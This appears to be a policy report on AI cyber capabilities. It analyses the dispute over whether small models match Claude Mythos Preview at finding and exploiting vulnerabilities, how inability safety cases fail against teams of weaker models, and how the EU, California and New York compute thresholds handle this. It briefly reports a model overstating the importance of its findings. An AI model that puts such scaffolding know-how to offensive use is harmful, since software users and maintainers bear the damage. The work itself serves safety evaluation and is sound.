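Negative results become outdated because new methods appear after the models are released. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys improvements such as tools, prompts and agent software. Most raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments by other researchers. The paper recommends a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the dangerous level. *An Approach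 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers setting such buffers in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

Evaluators can set an expiry date for a negative result with a similar calculation. Suppose they think there is a 9% chance that a certain kind of attacker can build a working team today, and a 3% chance each month that a new method makes it possible. After a year, the probability that such an attacker can build one is 1 − 0.91 × 0.97¹², or 37%. If the evaluators can tolerate 20%, the result expires after about four months. The 3% is a judgement, but stating it lets other people dispute it.

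A negative result should expire early if much better coordinating software is released or another team succeeds at a similar task. Evaluators would also need to rerun the experiment if a stronger downloadable model came out. The new model wouldn't contradict the original result, which covers components up to strength s, but it would give attackers a component that the experiment never tested.

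## Whether small models matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding bugs

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within two days AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, replied that small, cheap models could reproduce much of its analysis. Several other groups then ran their own tests, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the search the testers did for the models and what they counted as success.

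### What Anthropic claimed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's claims cover three stages of work. Finding a flaw means pointing to code that is wrong. Confirming it means showing that the flaw is real, for example with an input that crashes the program, and judging how serious it is. Exploiting it means building a working attack.

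Two of their examples became the standard test cases. One is a buffer overflow in FreeBSD's network file server, where the program copies more data into a block of memory than it can hold. They call this flaw relatively straightforward. The other is a subtle logic error in OpenBSD's networking code that lets an attacker crash the machine.

Anthropic's system already divided the work among copies of the model. The model first ranked each program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then each took a different file, with tools to run the program and a one-paragraph request to find a flaw, and a final copy reviewed the reports. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the famous flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The dispute is therefore more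 about how strong a team's components have to be than about one model against a team.

Outsiders can check little of this because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published. Human experts reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, but they saw only reports that had passed Anthropic's triage.

Carlini and colleagues' comparisons with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting bugs than at finding them. On about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on how one adds up the categories. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. In a separate experiment on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview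 did so 181 times.

### Recognising a flaw in a function someone else chose

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the first test by AISLE, whose founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the single function that contains the FreeBSD flaw and told them where its input came from. All eight, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters, recognised the flaw in one reply without tools. On the OpenBSD function, where the prompt also pointed to the arithmetic behind the flaw, only one of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, recovered the full reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B declared the code safe. Fort acknowledges the hints and says the results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

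A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had repaired the function. Fort tested seven models on both versions, running most of them three times on each. They flagged the flawed version in all 20 runs and the repaired version in 13 of 19, and six of the seven raised at least one false alarm. At those rates, an alarm raises the odds that the function is flawed by a factor of only about 1.5. The repaired function still looks much like the flawed one, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary sound code. GPT-OSS-120B made no mistakes, but three runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 63%.

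Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, published a contrary result in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) on April 17. It tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models it classes as open, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model ran eight times per condition with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Semgrep concluded that none of the five found either flaw "without extremely revealing hints".

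The models look better in the detailed scores. Given only the FreeBSD function, the three closed models identified the right problem in all 24 runs, and Qwen did so in 7 of 8. For DeepSeek, the text lists five misses and three empty replies, but the run-by-run table shows that it identified the right function in four of the eight runs. None of these runs earned full marks, which required details about the size of the overflow. On the OpenBSD function, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Qwen usually gave two of the three parts of the explanation, and Gemini missed the flaw every time.

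AISLE and Semgrep broadly agree that many models can recognise the simpler flaw once someone has picked out the function containing it, and that few can fully explain the subtler one. They disagree mostly about whether picking out the function is a small part of the work or nearly all of it.

### Searching a whole file

Vidoc Security, which also sells a code-security product, ran the most informative test of this. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent. People supplied the file, but the model under test split it into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent running the same model examined each chunk and could look at other files. In the table, Semgrep's figures count runs whose main finding named the right function and gave much of the right explanation, while Vidoc's figures count runs that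 found the same underlying flaw.

| Model and flaw | Whole file (Semgrep) | One function (Semgrep) | File split by the model (Vidoc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in every whole-file run but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, where it first divided the file itself. If the two methods were equally good, all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs by chance less than 1% of the time. This looks like real evidence that a model can divide up a search without help from a stronger one. However, running dozens of agents per file uses far more computing than reading the file once, and the prompts differed. Vidoc didn't count false alarms, so nobody knows what the agents on the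 other 41 FreeBSD chunks reported. Opus 4.6 was also one of the strongest public models at the time, so the test shows little about small models.

Vidoc also tried three other targets. Both models found a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs. They got only partial results on FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, another encryption library.

AISLE's second test did use small models on whole files. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code. In it, a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds while searching the rest of the program for relevant code. Six models each scanned the 1,653-line FreeBSD file three times, and they found the known flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120B found it in all three of its runs. On the repaired file, only one of 18 runs still reported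 that flaw.

The rounds of review seem to have helped a lot. GPT-OSS-20B flagged the repaired function in all three runs of the first test and in no runs of this one, though it also missed the real flaw once. But Fort checked only for alarms about the known flaw, so false alarms elsewhere in the file didn't count against a model.

Small models found the flaw in most of AISLE's runs, while Opus 4.6 scored zero in Semgrep's, and much of that difference comes from how the runs were scored. AISLE credited any surviving finding that matched the flaw, whereas Semgrep credited only the main finding. In 7 of its 8 whole-file runs, Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function after first reporting something else. Some or all of those runs might have counted as successes by AISLE's measure. AISLE also tuned its prompts to memory errors in this programming language, while Semgrep did not tune its prompts.

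Eight misses in a row are also compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. Semgrep says its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's agents could run the program to test suspected bugs. Semgrep doesn't say what tools its own models had. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the models ran in Claude Code with various tools.

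David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled test at University College London, described in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave each of three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, supplying the file that contained the flaw but no hints about it. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, including all three attempts at the FreeBSD flaw. Kimi K2 found none, although it had recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time AISLE showed it the function alone. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The models usually failed because they settled early on another suspicious place in the same file.

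The third model scored 1 of 18. David and Gervais call it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their methods belongs to a Claude Opus 4 model from May 2025, so the result may describe a much older system. Budgets were also tight, at 30 tool calls and 15 minutes per stage. GPT-5.5's attempts cost $61 and Kimi K2's cost $3.50, so Kimi K2 could have made about 17 times as many attempts for the same money.

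### Searching a whole program

AISLE then ran its scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort sorted them by confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40. Some were real, including one bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The project's security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. API charges for all of AISLE's scans and benchmarks came to under $100.

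This is good evidence that cheap models can find real, previously unreported flaws in a large program without being told which file to read. Fort also argues that because the scanner treats each file separately, scanning the whole kernel would find the known flaw as often as scanning its file did. The scanner would flag the flaw as often, but the finding would also have to rank in the top 30 to 40 among hundreds, and Fort doesn't report where it would have ranked. The earlier calculation for a search of this size showed that even a low false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real flaws. Fort also doesn't say what share of the reviewed findings were real, which models the coding assistants used, or how long the review took.

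He acknowledges that the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full commercial system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) avoids many of these problems because the flaws were not public when the models looked for them. It tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on about 150 files from a real product. Fixed software chose the files, each model rechecked its own findings, and a further review confirmed 265 separate security flaws. No combination came close to finding them all, and the best pair of runs covered 60%. 14% of the flaws were each found by only one model.

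They tested four models with a minimal prompt, then with a detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. Output, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for a small model with 31 billion parameters, 36% for a mid-range open model and 20% for a strong, cheap one. It rose by 2% for GPT-5.5, less than the variation between runs. This supports AISLE's view that a good system can make up for some of a model's weakness, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the map. Some cheap models found as many flaws as the stronger ones at about a tenth of the cost, but the strongest models made relatively few false reports. Mythos Preview wasn't among the four. The 265 flaws are those the models found between them, so the percentages don't account for flaws that all of them missed.

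Two other papers from 2026 offer suggestive evidence. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in an elaborate scaffold, found, at a cost of $1.39, a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos Preview had reported first. This is a single success on a flaw that was already known. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that one open model detected web flaws about as often as models from Google and OpenAI, although Claude did best and the Qwen models worst.

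### The audit

The table applies the tests from earlier sections to the six main studies. None of the studies includes Mythos Preview, so none compares it with weaker models at a matched budget.

| Study | Who decomposed the task | Component strength | Compute | Success measure | False positives | Hidden strong components | Whole task completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, single functions | The tester | Small or cheap | One reply per model | Recognises or explains the flaw | 13 of 19 runs on repaired code | The person who chose the function and wrote the hints | No: recognition only |
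| AISLE, scanner | Fixed software, one file at a time | Mostly small | Under $100 in total | Any matching finding; new bugs that maintainers accept | 1 of 18 on the known flaw; not reported for the kernel | Expert prompts; coding assistants and people in the final review | Partly: real bugs, no exploits |
| Semgrep | The tester | Three frontier, two open | 8 runs per condition; cost not given | Main finding, graded in detail | Wrong main findings only; no repaired code | The person who chose the file or function | No: finding only |
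| Vidoc | The tester chose the file; the model split it | Two frontier | 3 runs; under $30 per file | Same underlying flaw | Not counted | None needed: the components were strong | No: finding only |
| David and Gervais | The testers chose the file from public repairs | Two closed, one open | $3.50 to $88 for 18 attempts | The one target flaw | 53 reports, 6 on target | The choice of file | No: finding only |
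| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Fixed software | Small to frontier | 2 runs per combination; costs reported | Confirmed flaws, weighted by severity | Reported for each model | Expert prompts; the program map | Partly: found and confirmed, no exploits |

Small models can recognise a simple memory error once software or a person has narrowed the search to a file, and checking a large program one file at a time is enough to find some new flaws. None of these studies shows a small model finding the OpenBSD flaw from the whole file. For subtle flaws, they show small models succeeding only when given a single function and a hint.

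Epoch AI also found the advance in discovery hard to measure in its June 2026 assessment. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. There was also no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still left the best models room to improve.

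Some evidence does favour Mythos Preview. The forum essay cites XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing. XBOW found Mythos Preview much better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws when it could read the source code.

In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Semgrep later tried a direct comparison on one type of access-control flaw. Mythos found only 20 of 144 known flaws, and an open model, GLM 5.2, found slightly more with fewer false reports. The comparison isn't fair to either side, because Mythos ran inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep judged its findings by a different method from the others. In the same article, the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on which of three scaffolds it used.

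### AISLE's replies and the companies' interests

AISLE answers its critics mainly by citing its record. It points to three FreeBSD security advisories for its findings, the same number credited to Anthropic in that release cycle. It also counts more than 200 publicly tracked flaws found with models that are widely available or derived from open ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Fort concludes that Mythos is not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models, and cites a Berkeley count in which AISLE leads Anthropic in four of eight categories.

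The advisories are stronger evidence than any of the small tests because outside maintainers accepted the findings. They show that a good system can compete with Anthropic's at finding flaws without using Mythos Preview, but not that weak models are enough. Fort's first article says that AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and its commercial system contains a great deal of human expertise. The two companies also didn't work to a common budget, and the counts leave out flaws that either has found but not yet published.

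All the companies gain if readers accept their conclusions. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if people think that one of them is uniquely capable. AISLE sells a system and argues that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found that ordinary code analysis followed by a language model works better than a language model alone. Its product works in much the same way, and it calls the finding "not unwelcome". Vidoc ends by recommending its own tool. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each company defined success, but not to dismiss the data. AISLE deserves credit for publishing its transcripts and adding the damaging results on repaired code within days.

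### Confirming a flaw

There is less evidence on confirmation, and it is less consistent. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably comes mostly from this step, through fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW found the model less powerful at validating exploits than at auditing source code, and that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

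Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm because standard tools detect the faulty access when a program runs. Weak models may be able to use these tools. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system of open models that writes inputs to trigger suspected memory errors, and it found five previously unreported ones. The system depended on models trained for the job, and general-purpose substitutes did substantially worse. This report counts that extra training as added component strength. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a faulty login check, and Carlini and colleagues say that they too lack a near-perfect way to confirm these.

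AISLE's own kernel scan suggests that weak models need the most help with confirming bugs. The cheap model's review still left hundreds of findings, which people then checked with coding assistants.

### Building a working exploit

Here the gap between single models is large. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated networks also contributed to this.

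ExploitBench provides some of the clearest evidence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which covers 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the flawed version and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Programs then check which of 16 steps towards full control its exploit achieves, running the exploit several times under changed conditions so that a lucky guess won't pass.

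On ExploitBench, all the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also exploited 21 of the 41 to run code of its choice, while no other model did this with the same scaffold. One other model did it on 2 with a private scaffold. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both benchmarks, but the academics who wrote ExploitBench checked the transcripts from theirs.

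AISLE didn't test exploitation. Fort asked small models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but nobody built or ran the exploits. He accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models and argues that defenders seldom need it. His argument is reasonable for defence, but attackers need to exploit the flaws they find.

These results compare single models, so they don't show whether a team of weaker models could get further. The private scaffold's two successes show only that at least one model can do better than it does in the standard setup. A serious test of a team would give it the same total budget as Mythos Preview, with separate components for planning, writing and testing.

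### An experiment that could settle the rest

Experimenters could directly test AISLE's central claim, that the system matters more than the model, by running GPT-OSS-120B and Mythos Preview in both AISLE's scanner and Anthropic's scaffold. If changing the scaffold alters the results much more than changing the model does, AISLE is right for that task. Two more arms would compare weak models that divide the program among themselves with the same models working independently on the same budget. Adding models of intermediate capability would show where performance changes. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) already covers 27 models, from 350 million to 753 billion parameters, so testing a wide range is practical.

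The test would use 200 flaws, some real and some planted, in about 50 large programs. None of the flaws would be public at the time of the test. Security experts who don't take part in the runs would grade half of the flaws as simple and half as subtle. Every system would get the whole program and a general request, with no file names or hints. The experimenters would run every system at the same three spending limits and also record how many operations it uses.

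In the bug-finding test, each system submits at most 40 ranked reports per program, and reviewers who don't know which system wrote them decide which reports describe real bugs. The limit penalizes false alarms because each one uses up a report. With 200 flaws and success rates near 50%, the difference between two systems has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a near match from a large gap, which trials of three or eight runs can't do.

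In the confirmation test, every system gets the same 400 suspected flaws. Half are real, and half are repaired or harmless code that looks similar. The systems have to identify the real ones and, for memory errors, produce an input that proves the flaw exists. Using the same list keeps a system's weakness at finding flaws from lowering its confirmation results.

To test exploitation, the experimenters could use ExploitBench's ladder on an isolated network, with flaws that the software's owners have already fixed. They would publish only how many steps each system reached. They would put as much effort into improving the weak team as into improving Mythos Preview. As a positive control, they would include some flaws that a weak team has already exploited.

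A final set of runs would go from the untouched program to a working exploit, with each stage starting from the system's own earlier output. A team that finds half of the flaws, confirms half of those and exploits a tenth of the confirmed ones produces working exploits for 2.5% of the flaws. If the team matches Mythos Preview on each stage separately but falls well behind in these runs, the likely cause is the handoff of work between stages.

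## Using the results in safety cases and compute thresholds

In the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, nobody showed a small model building a working exploit. The developer of a small model could cite this as a reason to release the model, and a government could cite it as a reason to regulate only the largest models. Both would be assuming that attackers will use a small model by itself.

Developers can set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An inability safety case rests on the claim that the system can't do the dangerous task even without safeguards.

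### The inability argument step by step

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the argument into six claims. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, does much of the work. The second column below shows what changes if an attacker can combine the model with others.

| Claim | What a composite changes |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified ways that users or AI systems could cause the harm | The list has to include using the model as one component among several |
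| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't carry out any of these plans | A model can fail the whole task and still do a subtask that other models can't |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on the task) | The test has to include the best team containing the model |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability | The team's design also needs serious effort |
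| The model stays incapable for as long as it is in use | Other companies may release better partners for it |
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding plans | It also has to be about as good at designing teams |

The most serious gap is in the claim about proxy tasks. A model that repairs only 4% of the billing programs on its own may still be the best available at spotting rounding errors, which could be the one skill a team lacks. A model's failure at a task therefore doesn't show that it would add nothing to a team that can do the task.

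Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a safety case for offensive cyber capabilities. They break the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the developer has to show that the system doesn't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Two sets of security puzzles serve as proxy tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The pass marks are based on what people at each level can do with only internet search. The developer also has to show that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the system's ability, using tools, agent software and fine-tuning where they are relevant to the risk model.

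The template has no separate claim about combining the system with other models. A developer could add one, but some of the reasoning would also have to change. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks first, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning makes sense if abilities come in a fixed order, but it is less safe if a model that fails the easiest complete attack has one rare skill that a team needs for a harder one. Similarly, if a model is good at finding flaws but fails the exploitation puzzles, that failure is reassuring only if no other available model is good at exploitation.

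Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess what many AI systems could achieve by pooling their intelligence, and suggest measuring how the quality of the systems' research changes as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. But they focus on systems that one developer deploys, and mostly on systems that start coordinating by themselves. An attacker can combine these systems with other companies' models, which the developer neither controls nor monitors.

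They also expected that as models grew stronger, developers would rely less on inability and more on restrictions and monitoring. In cyber offence, the strongest models seem to have reached that point. GPT-6 Astra took control of Zero Energy in every run that finished, so nobody could honestly claim it was unable to. In 2026, the inability argument is most useful for weaker models, which are the ones an attacker would use as components.

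### Testing what a model adds

Let V(S) be the success rate of the best team that an attacker could build from a set of models S within a stated budget. If m is the new model and p is the danger level, the usual inability claim is

V({m}) < p.

If A is the set of models that the attacker already has, the new model's marginal contribution is

V(A ∪ {m}) − V(A).

The first quantity is a poor guide to the second, as these invented results for two models show.

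| | New model alone | Best team without it | Best team with it | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Second model | 60% | 70% | 71% | 1 point |

If the danger level is 50%, the first model passes an inability test but raises attackers above that level. The second model fails the test, although releasing it would change very little.

To estimate the new model's contribution, experimenters build the best team they can with it. They then replace it with the best model already available for that role, improve the prompts and tools again, and rerun the test with the same budget. If they skip the second round of improvement, the new model will look more important than it is, because the team was designed around it. They should also look for entirely different designs that don't use the new model. They should report the cost of each success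 too, because the new model may make the attack much cheaper even if both teams succeed equally often.

The result depends heavily on which models count as available. Open-weight models clearly belong in A, since attackers can keep their copies, but a closed model doesn't if its developer can cut off access. The template's baseline of internet search alone is out of date, because a novice in 2026 can also download a capable model. Updating the baseline would usually make a new model's contribution look smaller, so developers have an incentive to be generous about which models they count as available.

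Concluding that the new model contributes nothing takes a lot of data. Suppose the team repairs 55 of 100 billing programs with the new model and 51 with the replacement. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the new model could still be adding a lot. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 770 programs for each version of the team, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same ones.

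Clymer and colleagues' definition of causing a catastrophe supports this test. They count a developer's systems as causing a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. The developer has a reasonable defence if attackers could easily have used something else.

I think the defence is right for a single release but dangerous as a general rule. If a developer may release any model that adds less than 5 points, five releases that each add 4 points would all pass, but together they would take the best team from 30% to 50%. Two developers who release similar models in the same week could also each argue that their own model adds little because the other is available. Evaluators can avoid the first problem by measuring every release against a fixed set, such as the open models available on January 1, until they have a reason to reset it. They could avoid the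 second by assessing the two models together.

### What each result supports

The table sets out what a developer can claim after different experiments.

| Result | What the safety case can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A team of weak models reaches the danger level | The inability claim is false for this proxy task | Whether the real task is as easy to divide |
| A thorough search finds no working team | Success is unlikely for a stated kind of attacker with components up to strength s and budget B, until a stated date | Stronger components, larger budgets, other attackers and later methods |
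| A brief search finds no working team | The tested designs failed | Nearly all other designs |
| Replacing the new model makes no measurable difference | The model adds at most a stated number of points to this team on this task | Its value in other teams and on other tasks |
| Nobody has tested a team | Nothing about teams | Everything about teams, which the safety case has to declare |

A new model may still be safe enough to release even if a team that includes it can complete a dangerous task. If the team works equally well without the new model, the developer can drop the inability claim and argue that the model adds little risk. Otherwise, the developer has to argue that restricting access will prevent the harm, which isn't possible for a model that anyone can download.

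Goemans and colleagues' template lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim may fail despite the evidence for it. An untested team of models fits there, in an entry such as "No test combined this model with open models from other developers." Including the entry is much better than omitting it, because readers can then ask how likely the defeater is. Suppose evaluators are 95% sure that the model can't do the task alone, but think that even if it can't, there is a 20% chance that a team containing it can. Their confidence that the model can't do the task either alone or in a team is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, rather than the 95% that applies to the model alone.

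Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false, but they suggest probabilities like these as an improvement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler inability case, which lists capability red lines and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. This list has the same gap, because a team of models may cross a red line that none of its members crosses alone.

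Developers have little incentive to search hard for teams of models that would undermine their own safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also consider a "risk case" from independent experts, who argue that the system is dangerous. These experts would be well placed to build the best possible team around a new model, and paying them for each team that works would encourage them to search hard enough to make a negative result credible. Developers would also have to keep the safety case up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes safety cases in other industries as documents maintained from the start of development until the system is retired.

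### The legal thresholds

Governments have to decide which models deserve attention before anyone has written a safety case. Training compute is convenient for this because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave this figure in September 2026. The European Commission can amend the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms and hardware.

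In the EU, compute alone doesn't determine whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the compute-based presumption by showing that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model for other reasons. The legal criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

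The EU treats later changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original developer trains the model further, it still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Anyone else who modifies it takes on a developer's obligations only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk.

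A limit of one third is very high for the changes that matter here. The post-training improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost, so someone could turn a downloaded model into a much better component without coming near the limit.

California enacted its law in September 2025, and it is now in force. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning. It isn't obvious from the wording whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the original training.

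The law places its heaviest duties on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. They have to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise the assessments when they release a model. The law therefore requires part of the inability argument, but it doesn't prescribe which tests to run.

New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which defines a frontier model the same way California's law does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

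| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | 10²⁶ operations, as a definition |
| Further training by the original developer | Part of the same model | Counts towards the total |
| A team made up only of models below the threshold | No presumption, but the Commission could designate a component | Outside the definition |
| A team that includes a model above the threshold | The rules apply to that model | Harm counts only if that model materially contributed |

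None of the three thresholds adds up the training compute of separate models or counts the compute used to run them. The 5-billion-parameter components in the earlier compute example took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, about 3% of the EU threshold, and ten thousand copies would still legally count as one small model.

Both state laws define deploying a model to include making it available for "combination with other software". They also exclude harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A test of marginal contribution would be relevant evidence, but it may not settle whether a contribution was material. A model that did half the work in an attack arguably contributed materially, even if another model could have taken its place.

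A second exclusion covers information that people can already get in similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". So a developer can't claim it by showing that an open model would have given the same answer. This seems sensible to me, since otherwise each developer could excuse its model by pointing to an earlier one.

New York also dropped a provision that would have helped regulate composites. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models distilled from a frontier model, however little compute they used. The amended definition has no such clause, so a small model that has learned a dangerous subtask from a large one can fall below the threshold.

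California's legislators recognized part of the problem when they found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can know before training that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify that it is. A compute threshold does well on both criteria, but a threshold based on what a team of models can do would do badly, because nobody can measure that before the model exists.

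### Turning an exchange rate into a safety margin

Compute thresholds miss much of the danger if many weak models can cheaply replace a strong one. If combining models helps only when each is above some minimum capability, governments can set the threshold at the training compute that produces that capability and safely exempt models trained with less.

The following example is hypothetical, and shows how to turn an exchange rate into a margin. Take the invented grid from the section on component strength, where each doubling of the team raised the log-odds of success by g = 0.3. Let the danger level be 50% on sixteen-hour tasks, and suppose that an attacker can manage a team of N components. The team stays below the danger level if one component alone scores less than

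1 / (1 + e^(g log₂N)).

To get a compute threshold, suppose also that a single model reaches the danger level at 10²⁶ training operations, and that each tenfold cut in training compute lowers the log-odds by 1. The training compute of a component then has to stay below

10²⁶ / 10^(g log₂N).

The table gives both limits for g = 0.3, and for g = 0.5 in case the experiment underestimated the benefit of teams.

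| Team size | Solo score limit, g = 0.3 | Compute limit, g = 0.3 | Solo score limit, g = 0.5 | Compute limit, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10²⁶ | 50% | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 27% | 10²⁵ | 16% | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 12% | 10²⁴ | 3.5% | 5 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10²³ | 0.7% | 10²¹ |

A developer who worried only about single models would accept any score below 50%. If an attacker can combine a hundred components, the limit drops to 12%, so a model that scores 20% alone would fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend a "margin of safety" between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, and this calculation is one way to set its size.

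The score limits are more trustworthy than the compute limits, which need an extra assumption and are very sensitive to g. For a team of a hundred, raising g from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the compute limit by a factor of about 20. An estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 isn't precise enough to distinguish these two values. A government that chose the lower limit to be safe would cover the 5-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, along with many harmless models.

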